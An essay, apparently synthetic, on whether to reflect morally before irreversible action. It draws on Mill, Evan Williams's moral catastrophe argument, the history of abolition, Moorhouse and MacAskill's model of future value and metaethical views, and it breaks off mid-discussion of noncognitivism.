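# The value of moral reflection when present human values may be mistaken

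## The decision and the ideas it needs

Moral reflection is any process that people use to try to improve their moral views, such as argument, study, new experience or public deliberation. It takes money and time that could be used for something else. A person or an institution with something large to do can act now on the values it already has, or first investigate whether those values are right. Investigating first may be worthwhile, since most past societies accepted practices that now look gravely wrong, such as slavery, but it also makes people who need help today wait.

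Donors face the choice directly. GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, has to decide how much doubling a poor household's income matters compared with averting a death, and it calls the figures it settles on its "moral weights". According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*, the research organisation IDinsight received $474,374 in March 2019 to ask potential recipients of aid how they compare such outcomes. *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* explains why GiveWell recommended a further $299,083 in January 2025, most of it to try out new ways of asking. Money spent on surveys cannot be spent on bed nets. A survey can also only find out what people in Kenya prefer, and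 cannot confirm the moral judgement that a donor ought to defer to their preferences.

A legislature is in the same position whenever it makes a law that its successors will find hard to repeal. In 1861, the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment in the hope of preventing a civil war. If the states had ratified it, it would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery, and no later amendment could have lifted the ban. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that even defenders of slavery should have voted against the amendment, because they might be wrong and the country would have had no way to correct the mistake.

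Whole generations may face the choice too. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill lists events that he thinks are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now living and could have effects that last about as long as civilisation. They include a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first people who do not die of old age, the design of new beings whose preferences their makers choose, and institutions that artificial general intelligence enforces. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, to shrink by about a third this century. If he is even roughly right, a good deal depends on which values people happen to hold this century.

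### What the terms mean

Suppose that Alice has £20. She can eat out, or she can pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that will protect eight children against malaria for two years. In this example from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), Alice knows every relevant fact about what the money would do. She may still not know whether she is obliged to give it, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Moral uncertainty means being unsure what is right or valuable even when one knows the relevant non-moral facts. If Alice doubted whether the nets work, her uncertainty would be factual, and a good trial could settle it, but no trial could settle how much she owes to strangers.

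Whether a mistake is moral or factual matters more for how to correct it than for the harm it does. Williams compares an anti-Semite who thought genocide a just punishment with one who believed in a Jewish conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. The first had a false moral belief and the second a false factual one, but both beliefs supported the genocide. Better evidence might have changed the conspiracy theorist's mind, but it is much less clear what would have changed the other man's.

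A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Alice might have a credence of 0.3 that she is obliged to give up her dinner. MacAskill and colleagues think nobody should have a credence near 0 or 1 on contested moral questions, partly because equally thoughtful people disagree and partly because people are overconfident in general. In the psychological research they cite, subjects who said they were 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Those subjects were answering questions with known answers. Moral beliefs can't be checked that way, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that people are overconfident about them too.

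Some philosophers doubt that such credences matter to action at all. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill call this position externalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. On this view, what someone ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs or evidence about the facts, but not on her doubts about the principles. An externalist can still see some point in reflection, as a way to find out what the true principles are.

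Moral reflection is the attempt to gain moral information, and it can fail. MacAskill and colleagues define moral information as anything that ought to change a person's confidence in at least one fundamental moral claim once they have it. Arguments, experiences and intuitions can all be moral information. They deliberately leave open what, if anything, makes a moral claim true.

Philosophers divide on that question into realists and anti-realists. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Sayre-McCord defines realism more broadly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them get the facts right. Some accounts also require that these facts be independent of human opinion. Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes,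 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes three versions of their view. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth. Error theorists hold that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that these depend on what people think, as a diamond's price does but its being carbon does not. Which of these views is correct affects what it could mean to say that present values are mistaken.

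Lock-in is an event after which people can no longer change their values or institutions, or can do so only with great difficulty. MacAskill finds the word awkward because it suggests that change is impossible, while some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course but never will. He prefers a definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, quoted by Forethought, in which the long-run outcome for some feature of society is notably uncertain before the event, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability after it. For someone deciding whether to reflect, lock-in sets a deadline, because moral information that arrives afterward may be sound and still change nothing.

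### Mill on the fallibility of ages

John Stuart Mill gave a classic statement of the worry that a whole society may be wrong in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which defends free discussion against censorship by law and by public opinion. He wrote that people know in theory that they are fallible, but few take precautions against it. Those who distrust their own judgement rely on that of "the world", by which they mean their party, their church or their class, and it doesn't bother them that they belong to it by accident. The causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Mill thought that relying on the opinion of one's whole age was not safe either, since "ages are no more infallible than individuals". Every age has held opinions that later ages thought false and even absurd, and he was certain that future ages would reject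 many opinions that were widely held in his own.

This shows only that moral views differ between ages. The later views might be the mistaken ones, so anyone who wants to conclude that present values are mistaken needs a reason to think that the changes were, on the whole, improvements. Mill gives examples rather than a general reason. The example he finds most striking is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. Mill describes him as just, tender-hearted and open-minded, and thinks his ethical writings barely distinguishable from the teachings of Christ. Yet Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians out of a sense of duty, because he believed that reverence for the old gods held society together. His example is a good argument against complacency. But few rulers can have reflected more than he did, so it is also slightly awkward for anyone who hopes that reflection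 will correct moral mistakes.

Mill would answer that people correct their errors by "discussion and experience", not by solitary reflection. Experience alone is not enough, since few facts can be understood without someone to argue about what they mean. A judgement therefore deserves trust only while the means of correcting it are available, and the emperor was suppressing the people who might have corrected him.

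Mill also considers the objection that if the possibility of error were a reason not to act, nobody would ever do anything. Governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but that does not mean they should never tax or go to war. Mill replies that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent people from refuting it. He holds that the freedom to contradict an opinion is what entitles people to act on it.

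So Mill does not advocate waiting. His reader may act today, keep arguing, and correct the mistake tomorrow if the argument goes the other way. This seems correct, and it answers the idea that fallibility alone is a reason to delay. But it only works when the act can be undone, because open discussion afterwards cannot repair an irreversible one.

Mill also calls it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, and points out that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time. He thinks truth's one real advantage is that people tend to rediscover it over the centuries, until it reappears when its enemies are too weak to stamp it out. That advantage depends on people remaining able to change their minds for centuries, so a lasting lock-in would remove it.

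### The argument in four premises

Mill asked societies to tolerate dissent. He did not ask anyone to fund moral inquiry or to postpone a project for its sake, and an argument for doing so needs more than fallibility. It needs four premises:

1. *Error.* Present values probably contain serious errors.
2. *Discovery.* Reflection would find some of them.
3. *Uptake.* Someone would act on the findings in time.
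4. *Price.* The expected gain exceeds the cost, including the cost of delay.

If all four conditions hold for a decision, whoever has to make it should reflect first. The conditions need separate tests because any one can fail while the others hold. Historical evidence bears mainly on whether present values are mistaken. Whether reflection would reveal the mistakes depends on whether people who reflect come to judge better or only differently, and whether people would act on what they learned depends on laws and institutions. Working out whether reflection is worth what must be given up for it takes some arithmetic, which requires a view of what moral mistakes are mistakes about and of how to act while still unsure. If the act is irreversible, the decision-maker also has to judge when to stop reflecting. The most ambitious proposal is a "long reflection" in which humanity would work out what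 is valuable before taking any irreversible step.

MacAskill and colleagues base the error premise on the record of past generations, all of which, they say, committed tremendous wrongs because of false moral views. They think it would be extremely surprising if the present generation were the first to have even broadly the right outlook. Williams goes further and argues that a moral catastrophe is probably under way now. MacAskill and colleagues grant that slavery and the Holocaust also served the interests of the people in power, but they hold that common moral opinion enabled and strengthened these atrocities. That is plausible, but it leaves unclear how much of the harm a better morality would have stopped.

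Moral errors could also exist and remain undiscovered. A sceptic will say that ethics, unlike chemistry, never makes progress. MacAskill and his colleagues call this far too hasty. They say it is hard to look at the last few hundred years of work in ethics, by a tiny number of people, and not believe that there has been significant progress. This is the impression of three moral philosophers, and someone who regretted the direction of modern moral change would not share it.

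Uptake is easy to overlook because it is separate from the quality of the reflection. Williams imagines a philosopher who knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who knows how to make a net that spares them. Dolphins benefit only once the three share what they know and the result reaches fishermen or a legislature that can regulate them. GiveWell had a milder version of this problem, even though it both paid for the research and used it. Partly because of the survey in Ghana and Kenya, it gave more weight to health relative to income, but *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that the changes had no major impact on the funding it recommended to charities that year. On the standard way of valuing information, findings that wouldn't change what anyone does have no value for the decision, even if they are true. GiveWell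 could still use the new weights in later years, so one year's allocation doesn't reflect their full value. Across moral philosophy, MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the median philosopher's influence may be close to zero while the average is very high, because of a few figures such as Locke, Marx and Mill. But influence can be for the worse, and not everyone will think that all three made things better.

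The same authors guess that the world spends less than 0.05 per cent of its gross product on the question of what people ought to do. So small a share makes it more likely that cheap discoveries remain, though it does not show that they do. Reflection can also be worth its cost even if the premises about error, discovery and uptake are improbable. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 0.8 chance that her plans rest on a serious moral error, a 0.25 chance that a year of study would expose the error if it exists, and a 0.5 chance that her board would then listen. Her chance of benefiting is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or one in ten, so the correction has to be worth more than ten times what the year costs. It is unlikely to be worth that much if she is choosing between two similar charities, but more likely to be for people drafting a constitution that their grandchildren will be unable to amend. This calculation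 slightly overstates the value of reflection because it ignores the chance that a year of study would lead her to give up a view that was right.

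## Estimating the chance that present values are seriously mistaken

The donor considering a year of study had a one in ten chance of benefiting from it if, as she assumed, the chance of a serious moral error in her plans was 0.8. If that chance was 0.2, her chance of benefiting falls to one in forty. She can't look up the right figure, but Williams offers two ways to estimate it. One is to look at how often past societies went badly wrong, and the other is to count the ways in which his own society might be going wrong now.

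He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe when it is serious, large in scale and widely shared. The harm must be closer to death or slavery than to an insult. His benchmark for scale is about a million victims a year, roughly the number of Jews the Nazis killed per year during the Holocaust, so a single wrongful execution does not qualify. Responsibility must also extend well beyond the people who gave the orders. On this account, Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced bear some of the blame for slavery, as do people who opposed it less actively than they should have.

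Readers with strong political views may find the question too easy, because they can already name a catastrophe. Williams asks them to imagine that society works exactly as they think it should, and then to consider how likely it is that a catastrophe would still be going on.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use "moral catastrophe" more loosely in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). They apply it to any sufficiently large loss of value, whether or not responsibility for it is widespread. They point out that the present looks catastrophic from many moral perspectives. Opponents of abortion see over 70 million killings a year. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, most religious believers see a world in which most people follow the wrong faith or none, and communists see a capitalist world. Nobody could accept all these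 complaints at once, but anyone confident that nothing is badly wrong has to be confident that every one of them is mistaken.

### The record of past societies

The argument from history is that almost every society has had grave moral blind spots, even though many of its members sincerely thought they were doing right. People today are in much the same position, so they probably have blind spots too. Williams gives the example of the Romans, who congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. That was progress, but they still kept slaves and crucified people, and they had no way of knowing how far they had to go. Williams, who says he is not a historian, challenges his readers to name one society, other than his own, that avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and the routine use of torture.

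A generation could hold many false moral opinions without committing a catastrophe, and a society might stop committing atrocities long before it got everything right. *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) overlooks this when it defends the assumption that the present resembles the past, which it considers the weakest premise of the argument for such a catastrophe. It keeps the assumption on the ground that only an arrogant person would claim to have a complete and final understanding of morality. Williams makes a similar mistake when he says it would be naive to think that the present generation is the one that finally has the true values.

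It is also hard to say how many cases the record contains. Williams writes of hundreds of generations, but a Roman and his grandson did not arrive at slavery independently, and neither did later empires. One justification for slavery in the Americas, which the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, came from Roman law. It held that captors in a just war had spared the lives of the people they enslaved. However, Williams's argument does not need many cases. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating a chance from a run of identical results, assuming no prior knowledge. After *n* failures in *n* trials, it puts the chance of another failure at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If five independent societies all went wrong, the chance that a sixth will is 86 per cent. With a hundred, the chance that the next will is 99 per cent. Most of the doubt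 is therefore about whether the present is enough like the past for the formula to apply.

Large states provide the relevant record for this comparison, because a village of two hundred people cannot wrong a million a year, whatever it believes. Small societies can still do serious wrong. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, cites estimates that between ten and thirty per cent of all deaths in primitive societies were caused by other people.

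Earlier democracies did things that their descendants now condemn. Few let women vote before about 1920, Britain and France ruled large empires well into the twentieth century, and American states enforced racial segregation until the 1960s. An argument that modern democracies are an exception would therefore have to rest on those of the last few decades, which later generations have not yet had time to judge.

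The argument could hold even if moral progress is real. Suppose an old society had a 50 per cent chance of catastrophic error on each of fifteen independent issues. Its chance of avoiding all fifteen errors was about one in 33,000. If its descendants cut the risk on each issue to 5 per cent, they would still have a 54 per cent chance of getting at least one catastrophically wrong, but the expected number of errors would fall from 7.5 to 0.75. So even if every past society failed, later ones may have far fewer errors left to find.

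New powers also allow people to make new kinds of moral mistakes. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals in them each year.

### Grading the past by present values

All this assumes that the past was as bad as it now looks. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) separates the question of what the criteria for moral progress are from the question of whether actual changes have met them. Historians can help answer the second, but the first is a problem because people got their criteria from the history they are judging. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill call it trivial that values have trended towards modern values. People would tend to approve of where their views ended up, whatever process had shaped them. Huemer firmly believes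 in moral progress, but he too thinks people can't legitimately defend their culture by appealing to beliefs it gave them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think many past societies would, in turn, be aghast at how little the modern world cares about honour, loyalty and the virtues of a warrior. Modern moral theories can also conflict with common present-day judgements. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their wellbeing, so it counts additional people with good lives in a world's favour. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion inhabitants. On this view, the move to smaller families has arguably caused an enormous loss of wellbeing, although hardly anyone thinks of it as a moral disaster.

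The circularity weakens Williams's argument less than it might seem to. To conclude that sincere people often commit atrocities, one has to trust present opinion only about a few things, such as slavery and the torture of suspected witches. An essay in The Philosopher asks how anyone can be sure that slavery is wrong when reflective people with much the same emotional dispositions once thought it acceptable. But someone worried enough by that question to stop judging slavery wrong can hardly remain confident about her other moral opinions, so she ends up doubting present values even without Williams's argument.

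Circularity is a bigger problem for people who want to use the trend as reassurance. Whether moral opinion has been getting closer to the truth for centuries, and is fairly close by now, depends on what has caused it to change.

### Why slavery ended

Almost everyone counts the abolition of slavery as progress, which makes it a good case for comparing explanations of why values change. If people gave up slavery because they came to see the truth about it, their descendants' values are probably less likely to be mistaken than their ancestors' were. There is less reason to think so if they gave it up because the economy or the balance of power changed.

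Huemer prefers the simplest explanation, that slavery ended because it was unjust and people gradually recognised this. He points to other changes in the same direction. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments across Europe and most of the world abolished torture. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half of all countries have since become democratic. He argues that these changes all fit a single liberal outlook, which treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes gratuitous violence. They have gone on for centuries and reached nearly every society, so he thinks they cannot be a random walk. He compares them to how societies that once told different stories about the Earth's origin have come to agree on one. Liberal values also don't look like the product of bias, since one would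 expect culture and natural selection to bias people towards their own group.

If Huemer is right, present values are better than older ones, but they may still be bad. He allows that perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs amount to knowledge and that people may lack a great deal of moral knowledge.

The history of abolition only partly fits his account. Brown thinks people had more or less known all along that slavery was wrong, whereas if recognising the truth was what mattered, one would expect them to have acted once they discovered it. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters, which suggests that both sides had a guilty conscience, but very little changed until the American Revolution turned slavery into a political issue. Campaigners founded a society against the slave trade in 1787, and Britain abolished the trade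 in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Almost all the campaigners had other purposes as well. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important of the English campaigners, was in his twenties and hoped to make his name. The campaigners also shared many of the errors of their time. Hardly any of them thought of Africans as their equals, and Brown says that none really asked enslaved people what they wanted. People can evidently correct one catastrophic mistake while still making others closely related to it.

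Economic explanations of abolition have held up only in part. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, while the claim about ideas lasted longer. The New York Review of Books cites the historian Seymour Drescher's view that Britain committed "econocide" by abolishing its slave trade. Yet a practice can be profitable and still become easier to do without. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2019) draws on historical work by Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists could succeed only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. Earlier critics could call slavery wrong but had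 trouble imagining an economy without it.

Brown thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite industrialisation. He says that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. This goes slightly too far, since Vermont outlawed slavery in its constitution of 1777, ten years before the British abolition society existed. But if he is broadly right about the rest, the end of legal slavery in every country is closer to one event than to two hundred independent ones. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Brown for its podcast, sees a clue that abolition was contingent in the fact that only one persistent movement to ban slavery ever got going. The clue is ambiguous, because a movement that succeeds worldwide leaves nothing for a second one to do. The long wait before it might mean that nobody happened to start one, or that no such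 movement could have succeeded before wage labour was common.

Hopster makes a similar point about Huemer's other trends. Many changes in the same direction are surprising only if they are independent, and these were not. Opponents of slavery and campaigners for women's rights influenced each other, one independence movement inspired the next, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 after a world war. Meanwhile, many societies were growing richer and healthier. Hopster adds that the trend looks smoother than it was, partly because of selection bias and a Western point of view. All this makes the agreement of so many countries weaker evidence for liberal values, though it doesn't show that those values are false.

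Buchanan and Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that evolution left humans able to include or exclude outsiders, depending on their environment. On their view, concern for outsiders is a "luxury good" that becomes widespread and stable only in highly favourable conditions. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, explain that conditions need only seem threatening for the moral circle to shrink. Sauer (2019) objects that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to people who doubt that such progress can go far, because their view makes progress unrealistic in the harsh conditions where it matters most. If Buchanan and Powell are right, a society's conduct in stable times is a poor guide to the values it would act on in a war or famine. An estimate based on how decently people behave now would then be too optimistic about the long run.

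Philip Kitcher's *A method for moral progress* (2022) describes moral progress as moving away from a problem, and doesn't try to say how near anyone is to the truth. One kind of problem is exclusion, in which a society ignores the complaints of the people it oppresses. Abolition was progress because it overcame such a problem. We can say this without knowing what a perfect morality would look like, which makes the charge of circularity less worrying, although somebody still has to judge which complaints are justified. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, abolition is one of the changes he thinks were needlessly slow. He wants people to approximate an ideal conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected.

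If past progress came from complaints that people finally listened to, it will have missed the victims who could not complain. Forethought gives the examples of chickens, which cannot strike or organise, people who never come into existence, who cannot object to that, and digital minds, which could be designed never to protest. Brown compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks people do despite knowing it is cruel. So even if Huemer's explanation fails, the alternatives give some idea of where present errors are likely to be.

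### Fifteen chances to be wrong

Williams's other argument rests on the many ways a society can be wrong, not on history. It can be wrong about who has moral standing, what is good for people, how to punish, whom it must rescue, and what it owes to its successors, among other things. Within each area it can err in opposite directions. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, and a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human being, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, American culture may be pressing about a million women a year to raise children from accidental pregnancies because of a duty that does not exist. There may also be issues that nobody has raised.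 Williams's example is the possibility that every human brain contains a second, subordinate consciousness that has been bored and frustrated all its life.

Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident, on each of fifteen independent issues, that her society is not making a catastrophic mistake. Her confidence that it is making no such mistake on any of them should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. She should therefore think it slightly more likely than not that her society is making at least one such mistake, even though she thinks a mistake on any given issue is unlikely.

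Williams chose the 5 per cent risk per issue for illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. The chance of at least one error is 14 per cent if the risk per issue is 1 per cent, and 79 per cent if it is 10 per cent. The result also depends on how the errors are related, as the table shows for fifteen issues with an average risk of 5 per cent.

| Relation between the errors | Chance of at least one | Average number of errors if there are any |
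|---|---|---|
| They all occur together or not at all | 5% | 15 |
| They depend on whether the general outlook is sound | 23% | 3.3 |
| They are independent | 54% | 1.4 |
| No two can occur together | 75% | 1 |

Williams thinks his figures are conservative, partly because many possible errors exclude one another. He gives the example of a society that might punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both. Such exclusions do raise the chance of at least one error, but only slightly. If the fifteen errors consist of seven such pairs and one left over, and the pairs are independent of one another, the chance rises from 53.7 to 54.6 per cent. It would reach 75 per cent only if every error excluded all the others, including errors on unrelated subjects such as prisons and the treatment of pigs.

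More plausibly, errors are correlated. People bring the same habits of mind to different moral questions, so someone who gives too little weight to distant strangers may well do the same to animals and future generations. The 23 per cent in the table comes from an invented example of this. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a society's outlook is sound, in which case its chance of catastrophic error is 1 per cent on each issue, and a 10 per cent chance that its outlook is unsound, in which case the chance is 41 per cent on each. The average risk per issue is still 5 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05. But the chance of at least one error across the 15 issues is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁵) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.59¹⁵), or about 23 per cent.

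The expected number of errors is 0.75 in every row of the table. When errors tend to occur together, a society is more likely to have none, but if it has any, it probably has several. Funding moral inquiry is then less likely to uncover an error, but an inquiry that found the common cause could correct several at once.

Williams expects a full list to have far more than fifteen items. A longer list raises the estimate only if the new items add risks that the list doesn't already cover. Dividing "animals" into pigs, chickens and fish and giving each an independent 5 per cent chance would inflate the estimate, since much of the doubt about each is doubt about whether animals matter at all. The only way he sees to reject the argument is to find a general reason to think moral catastrophes are impossible, such as the view that there is no objective morality to violate.

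### How small errors could lose most of the future's value

Someone choosing for the long term also needs to know how much would be lost if future people acted on mistaken values. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and almost entirely as they please, without war or environmental destruction and with minimal animal suffering. They then list ways such a world could still fall far short of what was possible.

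Future people could make many serious moral mistakes, and often they would have no safe option, because the opposite policy would be catastrophic on some other moral view. The future population might be too small, if a world with more happy lives is better. It might include too many short lives, if a life makes the world better only when it contains more than some minimum of wellbeing. People might own digital beings as they now own software, or they might give them the vote and lose whatever was distinctively important about human values. They might fill the world with beings who feel constant bliss but have no friends or knowledge, which might be the best possible use of resources if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if other things matter too. Whoever reached other star systems first might keep them, or everyone might get an equal share and many people might waste theirs. Some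 environmentalists would consider settling them at all a catastrophe. Future people might also accept too much suffering, ban the most valuable goods, make everyone too alike, use up resources too early, or fix their values before reflecting properly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of factors, each scored between 0 and 1, to explain how a single flaw could do so much harm. In one of their examples, five factors score between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02. Several moderate errors can do as much damage as one severe error. A future that scores 0.8 on each of ten factors has a value of 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent of the maximum. It would have to score about 0.93 on all ten to keep half of the value.

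They also work out what happens if the scores are random. If the factors are independent and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future halves with each added factor. With five factors it is about 0.03, although the best future in a thousand reaches about 0.48.

These results depend on multiplying the ten factors together. If each factor instead added its own share of the value, scores of 0.8 would leave 80 per cent of the total. Multiplication seems right for some goods. A longer life is not much of a benefit if it is miserable, and Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that severe depression can reduce an otherwise very good life to about the level of an average one. But multiplication seems wrong for other goods, because it is hard to believe that a free and happy civilisation would lose nearly all its value because its members were too much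 alike. The true formula, if there is one, probably multiplies some factors and adds others.

Assuming that the factors are independent also makes the future look worse, because a society wise enough to get one factor right might tend to get the others right. In the extreme case, where five random factors always have the same score, the expected value is 1/6 instead of 1/32, which is about five times as high but still low.

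Many readers will feel that the common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a world could be. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, a future has less than half the value of the best one only if a fifty-fifty gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. They admit that the gamble does not seem obviously better when the certain future is wonderful, but reply that it is surprisingly difficult to find a plausible theory on which such a future is nearly as good as the best. The theory has to put a low ceiling on value, since otherwise a civilisation that spans galaxies would be far better than one that stays where it began.

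A view that puts a ceiling on value also has to subtract bad things from good things before it applies the ceiling. If it counts them separately, a civilisation that filled the 10²² stars within reach could lose more than half the available value because of bad things in a single star system. If it subtracts them first, a tiny change in the balance between huge quantities of good and bad can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one. This is strange, but it is also strange to prefer a coin toss that might end in extinction to a guaranteed utopia, and someone could reasonably find the coin toss harder to accept.

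Even if the model is right, a low score is no evidence of a moral catastrophe in Williams's sense, because people who achieved 11 per cent of what was possible might be living blameless and wonderful lives. The model also leaves out deliberate efforts to bring about the best outcome. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. After considering how people might come to agree on the good or move towards it through trade, he now estimates 5 to 10 per cent.

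### Making an estimate of one's own

Anyone estimating this chance should first specify which society it concerns, how many victims an error must have to count, and whether to include wrongs she already recognises. She can then list the issues on which that society might be catastrophically wrong, add an entry for issues nobody has thought of, and give each a credence. The chance of at least one error cannot be lower than the largest credence or higher than the sum of them all. Suppose she assigns 20 per cent to farmed animals, 5 per cent to each of six other issues and 10 per cent to the unknown ones. The chance must then be between 20 and 60 per cent. It would be 47 per cent if the errors were independent, but if she thinks they tend to occur together, she might settle on 35 per cent.

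The historical argument will probably give her a higher figure, and she should try to explain the difference. She may think that her society is unusually open to criticism or well informed. Those are good reasons if she has evidence for them, but an educated Roman would have said something similar. She can also test her method on the past. If Brown is right that people in 1750 already sensed that the slave trade was wrong, a Londoner making the same kind of list then ought to have included it. If her way of assigning credences would have given the slave trade 2 per cent because it was legal, profitable and normal, her present figures are probably too low.

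An estimate is also likely to be too low if every error on her list would be easy to correct, or if all the possible victims can vote and write to newspapers. It is probably too high if it rises whenever she describes the same doubt in two ways, or if she counts every departure from an ideal society as a catastrophe. She should also be suspicious if she can't describe any society, however decent, to which she would give a lower figure. And if she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her country punishes criminals far too harshly and a 60 per cent chance that it punishes them far too leniently, at least one of those numbers must be too high.

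## Saying what a moral mistake is a mistake about

A society can have a 35 per cent chance of being seriously mistaken only if there is something for it to be mistaken about. Most people who deny that there is an objective morality still think they can make moral mistakes. They disagree with realists, and with each other, about what makes something a moral mistake, and therefore about what reflection could correct.

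### Facts and customs

According to a realist, whether factory farming is wrong doesn't depend on what people think of it, even in a country where nearly everyone finds it acceptable. The most ambitious realists are non-naturalists. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *The despair of normative realism bot*, they believe in normative facts "over and above" natural facts, which are roughly the facts that could appear in a scientific account of the world.

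If realism is true, it is easy to see how a whole civilisation could be wrong, but harder to see how reflection would help. If non-natural moral facts have no effect on anything physical, including brains, it is puzzling why a year of arguing about ethics should bring people any closer to them. A realist can point to mathematics, where people make discoveries even though numbers don't affect brains either. But mathematicians have proofs, and they nearly always agree on whether a proof works.

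Other realists think that moral facts are natural facts, for example about what makes people and animals flourish. Lukas Gloor, a critic of realism, argues in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that this view makes a practical difference only if it predicts that philosophically sophisticated people would agree after ideal reflection. If he is right, evidence about whether reflective people converge is also evidence about whether there are moral facts. A naturalist could reply that some people might never accept the truth however long they thought about it, but she would then have to explain how anyone could tell who had found it.

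A cultural relativist takes moral claims to be about the norms of a culture. Ordinary language allows this reading, since "you ought to leave" can express the speaker's own attitude or, as Schwarz observes in *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty*, report what some set of norms implies. People can be wrong about what their norms imply, and reflection can reveal the mistake. A relativist can therefore criticize the American patriots who demanded liberty in the 1770s while owning slaves. But if a society's norms consistently permitted slavery, then on this view the first person in it to call slavery wrong was mistaken, and she became right only when enough people had joined her. This is hard to believe, and it greatly weakens the historical argument, because many practices that now look like errors would have been correct where they happened.

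In 1770, Philadelphia Quakers were turning against slavery while their colony allowed it, so it is unclear which group's norms applied to a Quaker living there. A relativist could appeal instead to the norms a culture would accept if its members thought them through, but then she must explain what thinking them through involves.

### Attitudes that are not beliefs

For non-cognitivists, someone who calls factory farming wrong is expressing an attitude closer to a desire than to a belief, as *Attitudinal Ambivalence* explains. She may still have reasons to reflect, since her hostility to factory farms might depend on a false belief about how hens live, or conflict with other things she wants. But non-cognitivists find it hard to explain how she could be 70 per cent sure that factory farming is wrong, and anyone who estimates the probability of moral error needs to make sense of that kind of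 confidence.

The difficulty, as MacAskill and colleagues explain, is that desires vary only in strength, while moral judgements vary both in how sure the person is and in how much importance they attribute to something. Someone might doubt that autonomy has great value in itself but feel nearly certain that bodily pleasure has moderate value. If the strength of her desire for autonomy measures how important she thinks it is, no other feature of the desire can measure how sure she is.

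Her certainty can't simply be how stable her attitude is, since people sometimes swing from one strong opinion to another depending on which newspaper they have read. Desires about desires don't explain it either. If a demon threatened to hurt her family unless she wanted to keep all her promises, she would strongly want to have that desire, without becoming any surer that promises matter.

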